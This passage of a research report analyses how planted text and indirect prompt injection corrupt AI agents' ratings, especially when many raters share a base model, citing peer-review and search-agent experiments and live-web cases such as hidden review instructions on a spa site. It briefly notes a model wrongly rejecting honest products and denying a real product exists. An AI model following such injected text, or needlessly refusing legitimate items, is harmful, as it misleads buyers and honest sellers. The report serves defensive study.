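# Injected instructions that corrupt many AI agents' ratings at once

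## How AI agents rate each other, and what an injected instruction is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools. It can search the web, call other software, exchange messages and, in some systems, pay for things. Agents with different owners have begun to buy services from one another. A buying agent usually has no information about the seller, so developers have borrowed ratings from human marketplaces. After a job, the buying agent gives the seller a score. A rating system combines the scores from many buyers into a reputation, which the next buyer checks before choosing a seller.

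An agent that scores a product, a service or another agent is a *rater*. The seller, service or agent that receives the score is the *rated party*. An agent's *base model* is the language model it runs on, and agents from unrelated companies can share the same one.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents query the community's opinion of a data source or tool before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. Cairn combines the ratings with a Beta model, a standard statistical method that estimates how likely the next use is to go well and updates the estimate with each good or bad report. Older reports count for less, and a score based on few reports stays close to a neutral value. Chard argues that such a platform is needed because no single agent can establish reliable knowledge about a shared environment. That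 takes corroboration from many observers, and the argument depends on those observers being independent.

### What happens when an agent writes a score

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents rating as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the item being judged. C is the context, which includes the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. P is the language model, and R is its output, which can be a number, a ranking or a written reason. Scoring one seller after one purchase is the simplest case, with a single item and an absolute score.

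The model's parameters stay fixed, so whatever makes a general-purpose model act as a judge of translation services must be in the text it receives. When an agent has just bought something, the material it rates, X, is also text. It includes the listing, the messages between the two agents, the output of the seller's tools, and the delivered work. Ordinary software then extracts the number from the model's reply and submits it, sometimes with a comment.

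### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents and their ratings

Most rating systems keep their records in one company's database. ERC-8004 is an exception, which makes it convenient to study. It is a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August 2025, and its contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. The standard is meant to let agents from different organisations find and hire each other without any prior relationship. It defines three registries.

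The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that its owner can sell, and a pointer to a registration file. The owner writes this file, which holds a name, a free-text description of what the agent does and the addresses at which other agents can reach it. According to the security notes in Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, cryptography can tie the file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

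The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. The first draft required raters to be registered agents and sellers to authorise each buyer's feedback in advance. A later draft from autumn 2025 dropped the registration requirement, kept the seller's signed permission and set a rating scale of 0 to 100. The deployed contracts have neither the permission requirement nor the fixed scale. As Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, any wallet address can now rate any agent without registering, putting down a deposit or showing that it bought anything. However, an agent's owner and authorised operators still cannot rate it.

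Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page in a public explorer of the registries, shows a real rating, dated 12 June 2026, of an agent that grades manners and etiquette.

| Part of the record | What it holds | In this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | The agent that receives the rating | 55140, on Base, a network separate from Ethereum's main one |
| Client address | The wallet that submitted the rating | One wallet address |
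| Value and decimals | A number, positive or negative, and the place of its decimal point | 83 with no decimals |
| Two tags | Free-text labels that name what the number measures | "accuracy" and "conduct-grader" |
| Pointer to a longer file (optional) | Room for a written review, the task and proof of payment | A file that describes the task |

According to the file, the reviewer examined the agent's declared role, registration, metadata and agent card (a machine-readable profile), and checked that the agent was present and responsive. Apart from that last check, the reviewer relied on what the rated party had written about itself, so a rating labelled "accuracy" can rest almost entirely on the seller's own documents. The file does not show whether the reviewer was a language model, a simple script or a person.

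The rater doesn't have to attach a longer file, and the useful parts are usually missing. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, cites measurements across Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base in which more than 98% of feedback records contain neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. A rater can later withdraw its rating, and the contract then flags the record but leaves it visible. Anyone, including the rated party, can attach a reply to a rating.

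The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might run the job again and compare the results, or rely on hardware that proves which code the agent ran. Such checks could help correct ratings that rely on the seller's documents. But Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of the registry on the networks they studied up to May 2026, and Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reported in September that developers had withdrawn it for rework.

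Singh also follows one purchase from start to finish. The buying agent searches the Identity Registry for a skill, fetches a candidate's registration file and looks at its reputation. It negotiates with the seller by message or calls the seller's tools directly. It pays the invoice, and once the work is done it submits feedback that refers to the payment. The seller supplies the registration file, half of the messages, the tools' descriptions and outputs, and the work itself. If the buying agent still has the exchange in its context when it writes the score, it writes the score from material that comes largely from the seller.

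The registry stores no overall score for an agent. A formula that turns many ratings into one reputation score is an *aggregation rule*, and the one built into ERC-8004 is the arithmetic mean. Anyone who wants a score names a set of raters and, optionally, a tag, and the contract returns (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n, where the v's are the selected ratings that nobody has withdrawn. The designers left more elaborate rules to outside services, such as the explorer behind the June record. As Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains, the explorer uses only values between 0 and 100 under recognised tags, gives less weight to wallets with little history, and distinguishes fifty clients with one rating each from one client with fifty ratings. This approach is reasonable as long as the fifty clients form their opinions independently.

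In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied data from Ethereum's main network up to 9 June 2026 and found that ordinary wallets supplied most of the feedback, while ratings between registered agents were rare. Ordinary wallets can belong to AI agents, since raters no longer have to register, so it remains unclear how many of the raters were agents. OB-David also acknowledged that high transaction fees probably make the main network a poor sample.

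The registry has grown a lot since then. ASPERN, a company that tracks the agent economy, had read 911,582 agent ratings by about the start of December 2026. But of the 236,802 agents with any rating, 217,859 (92%) had exactly one rater. The system is meant to produce reputations built up by many separate agents, but these are still the exception. A buyer has most reason to rely on a score when many raters agree.

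### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a language model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the item under judgment (X, in the notation of Al Masoud and colleagues) as part of the instructions (C).

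The candidate had access only to a document that the recruiter's system would process, not to the system itself. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection. It is the form that matters for ratings, because a seller normally cannot edit a buyer's prompt but can write whatever it likes in its own listing.

David C's title draws a comparison with SQL injection, an older bug in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers know how to prevent this, because a database engine treats commands and data as different kinds of thing. In a parameterised query, the visitor's text goes into a slot whose contents the engine never executes.

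A language model has no such slot. It receives one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next. The owner's instructions, the scoring criteria and the seller's listing all go through the same calculation. Training has made the model good at following instructions, and nothing in the calculation restricts it to the owner's. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

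Developers do mark the difference in other ways, such as putting the listing between delimiters, tagging it as the output of a tool, or warning the model that it comes from a stranger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering measures that don't create a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a reason. It measured how models internally represent the source of a passage, and found that the style of the text affects this more than its label does. A seller can therefore get a sentence in a listing to register as a user's request by writing it in that style, even when the platform's tags mark it as tool output.

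David C suggests thinking of the model as a *confused deputy*, a component with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The description fits ERC-8004 well. The registry's one rule is that a seller can't rate itself, but a seller whose listing contains a successful injection can choose its own score without breaking the rule, because the rating comes from the buyer's wallet. The buying agent doesn't have to do anything unusual, like leaking a file or sending money. It was going to submit a rating anyway, and the injection only changes the number.

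*Planted text* is any text that somebody puts where raters will read it in order to change the scores they give. A listing might contain the sentence "give this service the maximum score", or an invented audit report full of praise, which can raise the score without giving any order. Planted text is prompt injection only if it works by passing for an instruction, as the first example does.

### One text, many honest raters

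A product may have many ratings, all from real customers. Each rater's owner wants an accurate score, and the owners don't know each other. If the customers were human, their agreement would be good evidence about the product, because a trick that fools one person will not necessarily fool the next.

AI agents with different owners may still run on the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that most of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran models of their own. The index covers agents in general and has little information on raters in particular. Nine of the 30 products also let users choose between model providers, so a product's name does not always reveal its base model. If a few model families serve most agents, many raters of any popular product will probably share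 one. Text that one of them takes for an instruction may then affect the rest in the same way, so a seller has to write it only once.

In a Sybil attack, one party uses fake identities to pose as many raters. Xiong and colleagues found that such attacks are widespread on ERC-8004. When injected instructions corrupt the ratings, the customers and their purchases are genuine, so a search for fake accounts or missing receipts finds nothing.

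The rating record identifies the wallet that submitted the score, but the standard has no field for the base model that produced it. Someone who looks up a reputation can count distinct wallets, and even require proof of payment, without learning whether the raters run on ten different models or on one.

### Twenty raters on three models

Suppose 20 raters have each bought the same poor product and score it from 1 to 5. Twelve run on model A, five on model B and three on model C. Raters that share a base model form a *model group*, so the three groups make up 60%, 25% and 15% of the raters. The raters' 20 owners have no connection with each other or with the seller.

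A rater that judges the product on its merits gives it a 2. The seller has planted text in the listing, which all 20 raters read, and a rater corrupted by that text gives the product a 5. Under the convention in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, each star counts as 20 points, so the ERC-8004 registry would store the honest rating as 40 and the injected one as 100.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real markets are messier. Real customers would disagree somewhat about a poor product, even when nobody interferes. A planted text also rarely works every time, so researchers report its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which it produces the result its author wanted. The simplest version of the example ignores this and assumes that all raters running on the same model respond the same way. Experiments are needed to measure how closely real raters match that assumption.

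Finally, the seller may have tested the text against model A alone. Researchers say that planted text *transfers* when it was developed against one model and also works on another. The remaining eight raters keep their honest scores only if the text does not transfer to models B and C.

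## How planted text changes one agent's rating

In the twenty-rater example, one planted text raised a poor product's score from 2 to 5. Researchers have measured similar shifts, mostly in language models that review scientific papers or recommend products. None of those models had bought anything from the party they judged, so the results apply to marketplaces only by analogy.

### From the listing to the score

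Planted text can change a score only if ordinary software passes it to the model. That software converts PDFs, web pages and other formats into plain text.

Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the file is converted. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) put sentences into PDFs in white letters on a white background and in letters too small to notice. Programs that extract the text stored in the file passed both kinds on to the model, while programs that read an image of the page dropped both. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) altered a font so that a person would see a harmless copyright notice where the stored characters spelled out an instruction. Hiding the text matters less when no person opens the listing, because the seller can then write to the rater openly.

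The position of the planted text in the rater's context makes some difference, although experiments disagree about how much. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, hid the same instruction at different points in papers that GPT-5-mini then scored out of 10. The share of papers that got an 8 was 62.7% with the instruction on the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it on the last page. Li and colleagues found a much larger gap with Gemini-3-Flash. Text at the bottom raised the scores of 91% of the weaker papers, and it worked clearly better there than anywhere else. Delivered work comes at the end of a job, so a seller may well write the last thing a buying agent reads before scoring.

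Planted text can change a model's rating while leaving its written reasons almost intact. When Zhu and colleagues hid a general request for a positive review, GPT-5-mini's scores rose, but the topics it praised and criticised stayed nearly the same. Checking the written reviews would therefore have revealed little sign of tampering.

The software that submits the rating can check that the number is on the scale. This would catch some errors, such as the 4s that several of the models Keuper tested gave on a scale that has no 4. It would not catch an injected top score, because that score is on the scale.

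### What the peer-review experiments measured

The most direct measurements come from peer review. A paper's author writes everything the reviewing model reads, much as a seller writes its own listing, and the model returns a score.

Keuper took 1,000 random submissions to the 2024 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had ten models review them. The review instructions described ICLR as a selective venue that accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. Each model reviewed the papers with nothing added, with two added sentences that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and with two that criticized the paper and asked for low scores. The table gives the percentage of papers that received a score of "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such scores 43% of the time.

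| Model | Nothing added | Favourable text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94 | 99 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

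Most of these models already rated papers so highly that favourable text could hardly raise their ratings. The hostile text gives a better idea of the size of the effect, because it took five models from accepting most of the papers to accepting none. The three models at the bottom hardly reacted, but they also followed the owner's instructions poorly, since more than half of their ratings were numbers that aren't on the ICLR scale. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate, though results from newer models make this look less like a general rule.

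The set-up also favours the attacker. The planted sentences came before the paper, in the part of the prompt where a user's request would normally go, so little distinguished them from a real request.

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a better chance of resisting the planted text by telling it to be critical and supplying a sample paper for each possible score. They hid the text inside the PDF. Across 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS (another large machine-learning conference), a general instruction to be positive raised the average score from about 6.86 to 7.21. No paper got a 10, and repeating the instruction up to nine times hardly changed the result.

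A more specific hidden instruction, which named the score to give, was far more effective. With it, GPT-5-mini gave 10 out of 10 in 30% of cases, a score it had never given otherwise. The older GPT-4o-mini did so for nearly 57% of the papers. Another instruction, to list only one weakness, worked in 30% of GPT-5-mini's reviews and 81% of GPT-4o-mini's.

In the twenty-rater example, an honest rater gives a 2 and a corrupted one gives a 5. A rater that the text fools 30% of the time would therefore average 2.9, and one that it fools 57% of the time would average 3.7. These averages are calculated, and they assume that a success rate on papers would hold for products.

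The wording of planted text strongly affects whether it works, and some of the text that real authors have used seems to be useless. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, took a hidden instruction from real preprints and added it to two rejected papers. GPT-4o reviewed each version five times. One paper's average went from 8.3 to 8.7, the other's stayed at 8, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. This test was very small. The same team then wrote its own texts, with markers designed to draw the model's attention, and these generally succeeded on 26 rejected papers. Li and colleagues found that wording affected Gemini-3-Flash more than position or repetition did, and their strongest version controlled almost every outcome. A seller who tests several wordings could therefore do better than the published averages for simple wordings.

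Li and colleagues also ran the widest comparison of models, testing twelve on 898 papers with one hidden instruction at the top of each. For each model, they looked at the papers it had scored below 8 without the instruction. When the instruction was added, Gemini-3-Flash raised its score for 76% of these papers and GPT-4o-mini for 68%. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, raised its score for 9.5% and gave fewer than 2% an 8 or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar results. Some of GPT-5.4's 9.5% may be ordinary variation between runs, since the measure counts only the scores that rose.

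So newer models can follow an owner's scoring instructions and still resist this text, at least in some families. But the text's success rate on a single model can vary widely with the papers being rated. With the same hidden text, GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 96% of the weaker NeurIPS 2022 papers but only 26% of the weaker ICLR 2025 papers.

### Claims that contain no command

All of the texts so far told the model what to do. A filter can look for such orders, and developers can train a model to distrust them when they appear in a stranger's document. An invented security certificate or customer survey contains no orders to catch. It looks like the material a rater is supposed to weigh, and an honest seller's certificate looks exactly the same, so somebody has to check whether the claim is true.

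In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. They tested 13 models as search agents, which look things up on the web before answering a question. The 44 questions asked for help with health, finance, law and consumer technology, and each could be answered with a product or service. A program between the agent and the search engine replaced one to three of the ten results with pages promoting a brand the researchers had chosen. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer recommended the brand.

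| What the planted pages contained | Average success, 13 models (%) | Success on Gemini-3-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command to the agent | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Hidden false evidence, with no command | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| A claim in the search summary only | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8 | 72.7 |
| An authoritative page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2 | 65.9 |

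The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because the pages and hiding places were identical and only the wording differed. On Gemini-3-Flash, the command worked on one of 44 questions and the false evidence on eight. Across all 13 models, the command worked twice and the false evidence 14 times, so the difference is real but comes largely from Gemini-3-Flash. The most successful attacks gave no commands, but wording can't explain all of the variation in the table because the lower rows also change the number of pages and how visible the claims are.

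Gemini-3-Flash recommended a brand 39% of the time when it saw one page favouring it, 55% with two different pages and 77% with three. Repeating a single page made no difference. The model gave extra weight to each page that looked like a new source, even though one author had written them all to fake a consensus.

These models were advising a buyer before a purchase. A rater that has already used the service has some evidence of its own, and a plainly bad translation may affect its rating more than an invented award, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. False claims probably do the most damage to ratings like the June record on ERC-8004, where the reviewer relied almost entirely on the seller's own documents.

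Some models resisted nearly every attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the brand in none of its 264 attacked cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in two. Chen and colleagues then asked which skill, an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, to install, and planted three pages that agreed on a skill they had made up. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also rejected honest products. When asked about OpenClaw, an existing open-source assistant, with nothing planted, it denied that the product or its skills existed in 8 of 10 cases.

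### Raising one's own score, lowering a rival's

A seller needs no special access to inflate its own rating, because the rater has to read some of what the seller wrote, such as its listing. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume that an attacker's pages would appear in the search results.

Deflating a rival's rating takes more work, because the planted text has to reach agents that are rating the rival. The attacker can put the text on a public web page that a rater finds when it looks up the rival. Because ERC-8004 lets anyone give feedback or reply to it, the attacker can also put the text in the rival's feedback. Text placed there only matters if later raters read old feedback before they write their own.

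A seller can also put the attack in its own listing, where an agent comparing several sellers may read it. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar case in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The website of a spa in Costa Rica contained invisible instructions for AI tools to write a positive review, leave out criticism and compare the spa favourably with others.

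In Keuper's experiment, the hostile text was next to the paper it attacked, where a rival could rarely write. The drop from 94% to 0% therefore measures how a rater responds once the text is there, but not how often a rival could put it there.

Planted text can also stop an agent from giving a rating at all. Collu and colleagues describe an author who suspects reviewers of using a chatbot and plants text that makes the chatbot refuse to write a review. Unit 42 lists pages that make an AI assistant decline to process them, for example by triggering its safety filters. A bad seller could use the same method to stop dissatisfied agents from filing a score. The missing ratings would leave no trace, and the average would be calculated from the rest.

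A cautious model can have a similar effect on honest sellers if it gives real products low scores, or none, because their category looks suspicious. Chen and colleagues point out that this can help an attacker when someone has filled the category with fabricated brands.

### Planted text on the live web

In June 2025, readers found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in several preprints, at least some of which had been accepted at leading conferences. ICLR's 2026 policy treats such instructions as research misconduct, according to Li and colleagues.

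The most determined attack Unit 42 found was on a scam page selling "military" glasses, which it first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Some used invisible lettering, some were in other languages, and some appeared only after the page had loaded, presumably so that at least one would get past any filter. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported attack of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case of one succeeding against an ad checker in actual use. A personal site contained instructions for AI hiring tools to label its owner extremely qualified.

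In Unit 42's data, 9.5% of the intents were to get past AI moderation. The most common intent, at 28.6%, was to make the AI produce something irrelevant, and many of these attempts look like jokes or protests against scraping. Nearly 38% of the planted prompts were in plain visible text.

None of these cases involves agents rating other agents, and all of them are evidence of attempts. How often the text worked is unknown.

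### Current models, and why figures for actions may mislead

AI companies publish some robustness figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find injections. Its direct attacks, which arrive in the user's own message, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which arrive through a web page, a file or a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on its sibling Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The indirect figures are the relevant ones for ratings. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer generation, in September.

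How often injected instructions succeed depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

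A study by Chen and colleagues, conducted outside Google, reports 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, both released in 2026. These figures measure recommendations, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's. None of the peer-review or endorsement experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). How far planted text moves those models' scores is an open question. Many raters may run on cheaper models anyway, since scoring a small purchase hardly justifies using the most expensive one.

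An attack success rate like 3% does not show that 3% of ratings would be corrupted, because companies largely test injection on agents that act. The card for Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, covers injection under "Prompt Injection in Agentic Systems" in its chapter on agentic safety, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A typical attack on such an agent pushes it into a step outside its task, which both training and monitoring software can target, but a corrupted rating involves no such step.

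An attack can also shift a score slightly, whereas an attack on an action tends to succeed or fail outright. The general instruction that Zhu and colleagues tested never got GPT-5-mini to give a 10, but it still raised the average score by about a third of a point. In Chen and colleagues' study of recommendations, 15% of the failed attacks that used a chain of citations still moved the answer noticeably towards the brand, compared with 2.5% of the failed hidden commands. They also found that models judge the damage poorly. On consumer-technology questions where an attack had succeeded, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1, while an outside auditor rated it at 0.30.

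These figures could also overstate the effect of a real seller's text, because GPT-Red exists to find attacks that work and most sellers will write something cruder. In the test by Collu and colleagues, a text that real authors had used had almost no effect. Each rater reads a seller's text only once, but the figure for 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 is still relevant alongside the single-attempt figure, because the seller can rent the same model, try 200 wordings in private, and publish only the one that worked.

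## Why raters built on the same model move together

The success rates in the last section are for one rater reading one text. A reputation combines ratings from many raters, and those rates do not show whether twenty raters would be corrupted by a planted text together or only a few at a time, which depends on how much the raters have in common.

### What the raters share and what differs

Raters built on the same model use the same weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. Given the same text, they calculate the same probability for every possible next token. They also share the model's safety training, so if it taught the model to distrust a blunt order for a top score but not a fake note from an auditor, every rater has that weakness.

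Agents built on the same model can share habits that have nothing to do with attacks. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave shopping agents a choice of three businesses that differed only in their place in a list. Agents on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each place about equally often. Agents on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third business 57% of the time when looking for a restaurant and 67% when looking for a contractor. If a hundred shoppers used that model, its bias toward the third place would look like many people independently preferring the same business.

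The raters of a product also read the same listing. Li and colleagues found that an injected text's success on one model can vary widely from paper to paper. If some products' ratings are likewise easy to inflate, they are easy to inflate for every rater on the model.

Raters built on the same model still differ in other ways. Each owner writes its own system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before any task), and one may ask for strict scoring while another asks only for a number. Owners use different software to fetch and convert a listing, and a rater never reads hidden text that its software drops. Each rater's context also contains its own purchase, with its own messages and results. A model usually picks each token at random according to the calculated probabilities, so two identical raters can give different scores. This randomness matters only when the probabilities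 are close. If the planted text has raised the probability of a 5 to 99%, nearly every rater will give a 5.

The evidence is mixed on how much these differences reduce shared mistakes when there is no planted text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better and measured the correlation between their mistakes. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means that the judges always go wrong together. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their extra training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Judges with different prompt styles shared as many mistakes as judges with the same one.

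The comparison between model families gave mixed results. On one dataset, judges from the same family shared more mistakes than judges from different families, by 0.19. On another they shared slightly fewer, by 0.08, the opposite of what Hossain and colleagues had predicted. So a shared model does not reliably indicate shared mistakes in ordinary judging. Different models can also share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine gave about two independent votes' worth of information, whatever the prompt or temperature (the setting that controls random choice).

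Planted text is a different case because it pushes every rater towards one particular wrong answer. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested injections on web tasks against four combinations of agent software and base model. The attacks succeeded between 42% and 69% of the time, and neither the software nor the model alone predicted how an agent would fare. The model still matters a good deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) attributes differences in robustness in a public red-teaming competition to the models themselves rather than to how many people attacked each one.

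### A model with two probabilities

Suppose a planted text works on a base model with probability π. If it works, each rater built on that model follows it with probability p, independently of the others. If it doesn't, no rater follows it. So π accounts for everything the raters share, while p accounts for everything that differs between them.

A single rater is then corrupted with probability πp. Two raters are both corrupted with probability πp², because the text has to work only once but each rater has to follow it separately. If the raters were independent, the probability would be (πp)², which is smaller. The gap between the two, πp²(1 − π), is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of one rater's outcome, πp(1 − πp), gives the correlation:

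correlation = p(1 − π) / (1 − πp)

Take π = 0.3 and p = 0.8. Each rater is corrupted 24% of the time, and the correlation between two raters is about 0.74, which is about twice what Hossain and colleagues measured for the two Qwen judges. (Both inputs are invented, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.)

If all 20 raters share the model, rather than 12 as in the earlier example, the text has about a 30% chance of corrupting at least 11 of them. If each rater failed independently 24% of the time, that chance would be about 0.3%. The average number of corrupted raters is 4.8 in both cases.

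Adding raters built on the same model doesn't help. In 30% of cases the injected text works, and then about 80% of the raters follow it, however many there are. With three raters, the chance that at least two are corrupted is 27%, against 15% if they were independent. With 2,000 raters, the chance of a corrupted majority is 30%, but it would be practically zero if they were independent.

This also shows why it is hard to estimate the risk to ratings from published success rates. When Zhu and colleagues hid an instruction that named the score to give, GPT-5-mini gave a perfect 10 in 30% of cases. The text might have a 30% chance of working on any paper in any run (π = 1, p = 0.3), or it might always work on 30% of the papers and never on the rest (π = 0.3, p = 1). For 20 raters built on the same product, the chance of a corrupted majority is under 2% in the first case and 30% in the second.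 Telling the two cases apart requires running the same text on the same item many times.

The model leaves out a lot. Some raters will have stronger prompts than others, and a text can have a partial effect, such as raising a score by a point without taking it to the top.

### A seller who tests the text first

A seller can raise π by testing wordings in private. Suppose the seller writes ten wordings, each with a 30% chance of working, and tries each one once on the model that the raters use. Even a working text sometimes fails, so each trial has a 24% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%. Under these assumptions only a working text can succeed, so the seller publishes one that did, and π for that text is 1. The ten wordings probably aren't independent, since one person wrote them all, which would lower the 94%, but a seller can also try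 a few hundred.

The next table shows what happens to 20 raters as π rises, with p still at 0.8.

| Chance that the text works (π) | Average number of corrupted raters | Correlation between raters | Chance of at least 11 corrupted raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.74 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 9.6 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.29 | 90% |
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 99.7% |

The correlation between raters is highest when the attack hardly ever works, and zero when it corrupts 16 raters out of 20. This is because correlation measures how much seeing one rater fail helps you predict whether the next will. If the injected text is certain to work, you already know that each rater has an 80% chance of failing, so seeing one fail doesn't change your prediction for the next.

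A platform with low measured correlation between its raters could therefore be completely safe or completely compromised. It would learn more by estimating how many raters would follow the most effective text a determined seller could find. For a tested text, that number depends only on p, so the only protection within a group of raters on the same model comes from differences in their prompts, software and experience of the purchase.

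### Why a shared model attracts attacks

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in other settings and calls it *monoculture collapse*. Organisations often add agents so that one catches what another misses. If the agents run on the same model, one adversarial prompt can make all of them fail at once, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. The paper gives the invented example of a fraud-detection system with five agents, each fine-tuned for a different job from the same base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misreads, all five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because no agent disagreed.

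They suggest testing for this by giving every agent the same cases, some familiar and some new, and checking for new cases where the agents are unanimous and wrong. They also warn that measuring how similar the agents' answers look can mislead, since two agents may express the same opinion in different words. Their guidance is for a single organisation that controls all of its agents. In an open rating market, no one can run the test on everybody's raters, or even list which models those raters use.

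Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat the shared model as a financial regulator would treat a shared exposure. Each agent's losses have a private part and a part that comes from a shock to the common model. As the number of agents grows, the private parts average out, but the common part doesn't. This is the same result as the 30% above, which doesn't change however many raters join.

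They then let an attacker choose the target. Attacking the shared model costs more than attacking a single agent, because the shared model is better defended and the attack draws more attention. But the gain grows with the number of agents that use it. In simplified notation, the shared model is the better target once the number of agents exceeds

K* = (D + s) / m

where D is the extra cost and risk of attacking the shared model, s is the gain from attacking one agent alone, and m is the gain per agent from attacking the shared model. If a seller gains 1 unit from each corrupted rating, and finding a text that works on the model costs 5 units more than fooling one rater some other way, K* is 6. With more than six raters on the model, the general text is worth the trouble.

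Nagaraj and Lee also let the attacker choose how much effort to put in. The chance of a successful attack on the shared model (π in this report) then rises with the number of agents that use it, so raters on the most popular model should expect the most thoroughly tested injected texts. A company can raise K* by hardening its model, and some models do seem much harder to attack than others. The paper's numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real deployment, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives no evidence of its size.

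### A simulated market where the model decided who got paid

The *Magentic Marketplace* experiments come closest to showing how many agents on one model respond to the same planted text. Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market where AI assistant agents shop for customers and AI service agents sell for businesses. The agents can search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay.

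The customers and businesses are synthetic. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The purchase succeeds only if the business supplies every item and amenity the customer asked for, and the agent is told to find the cheapest business that does. The researchers used two domains, Mexican restaurants and building contractors, and repeated each experiment five times.

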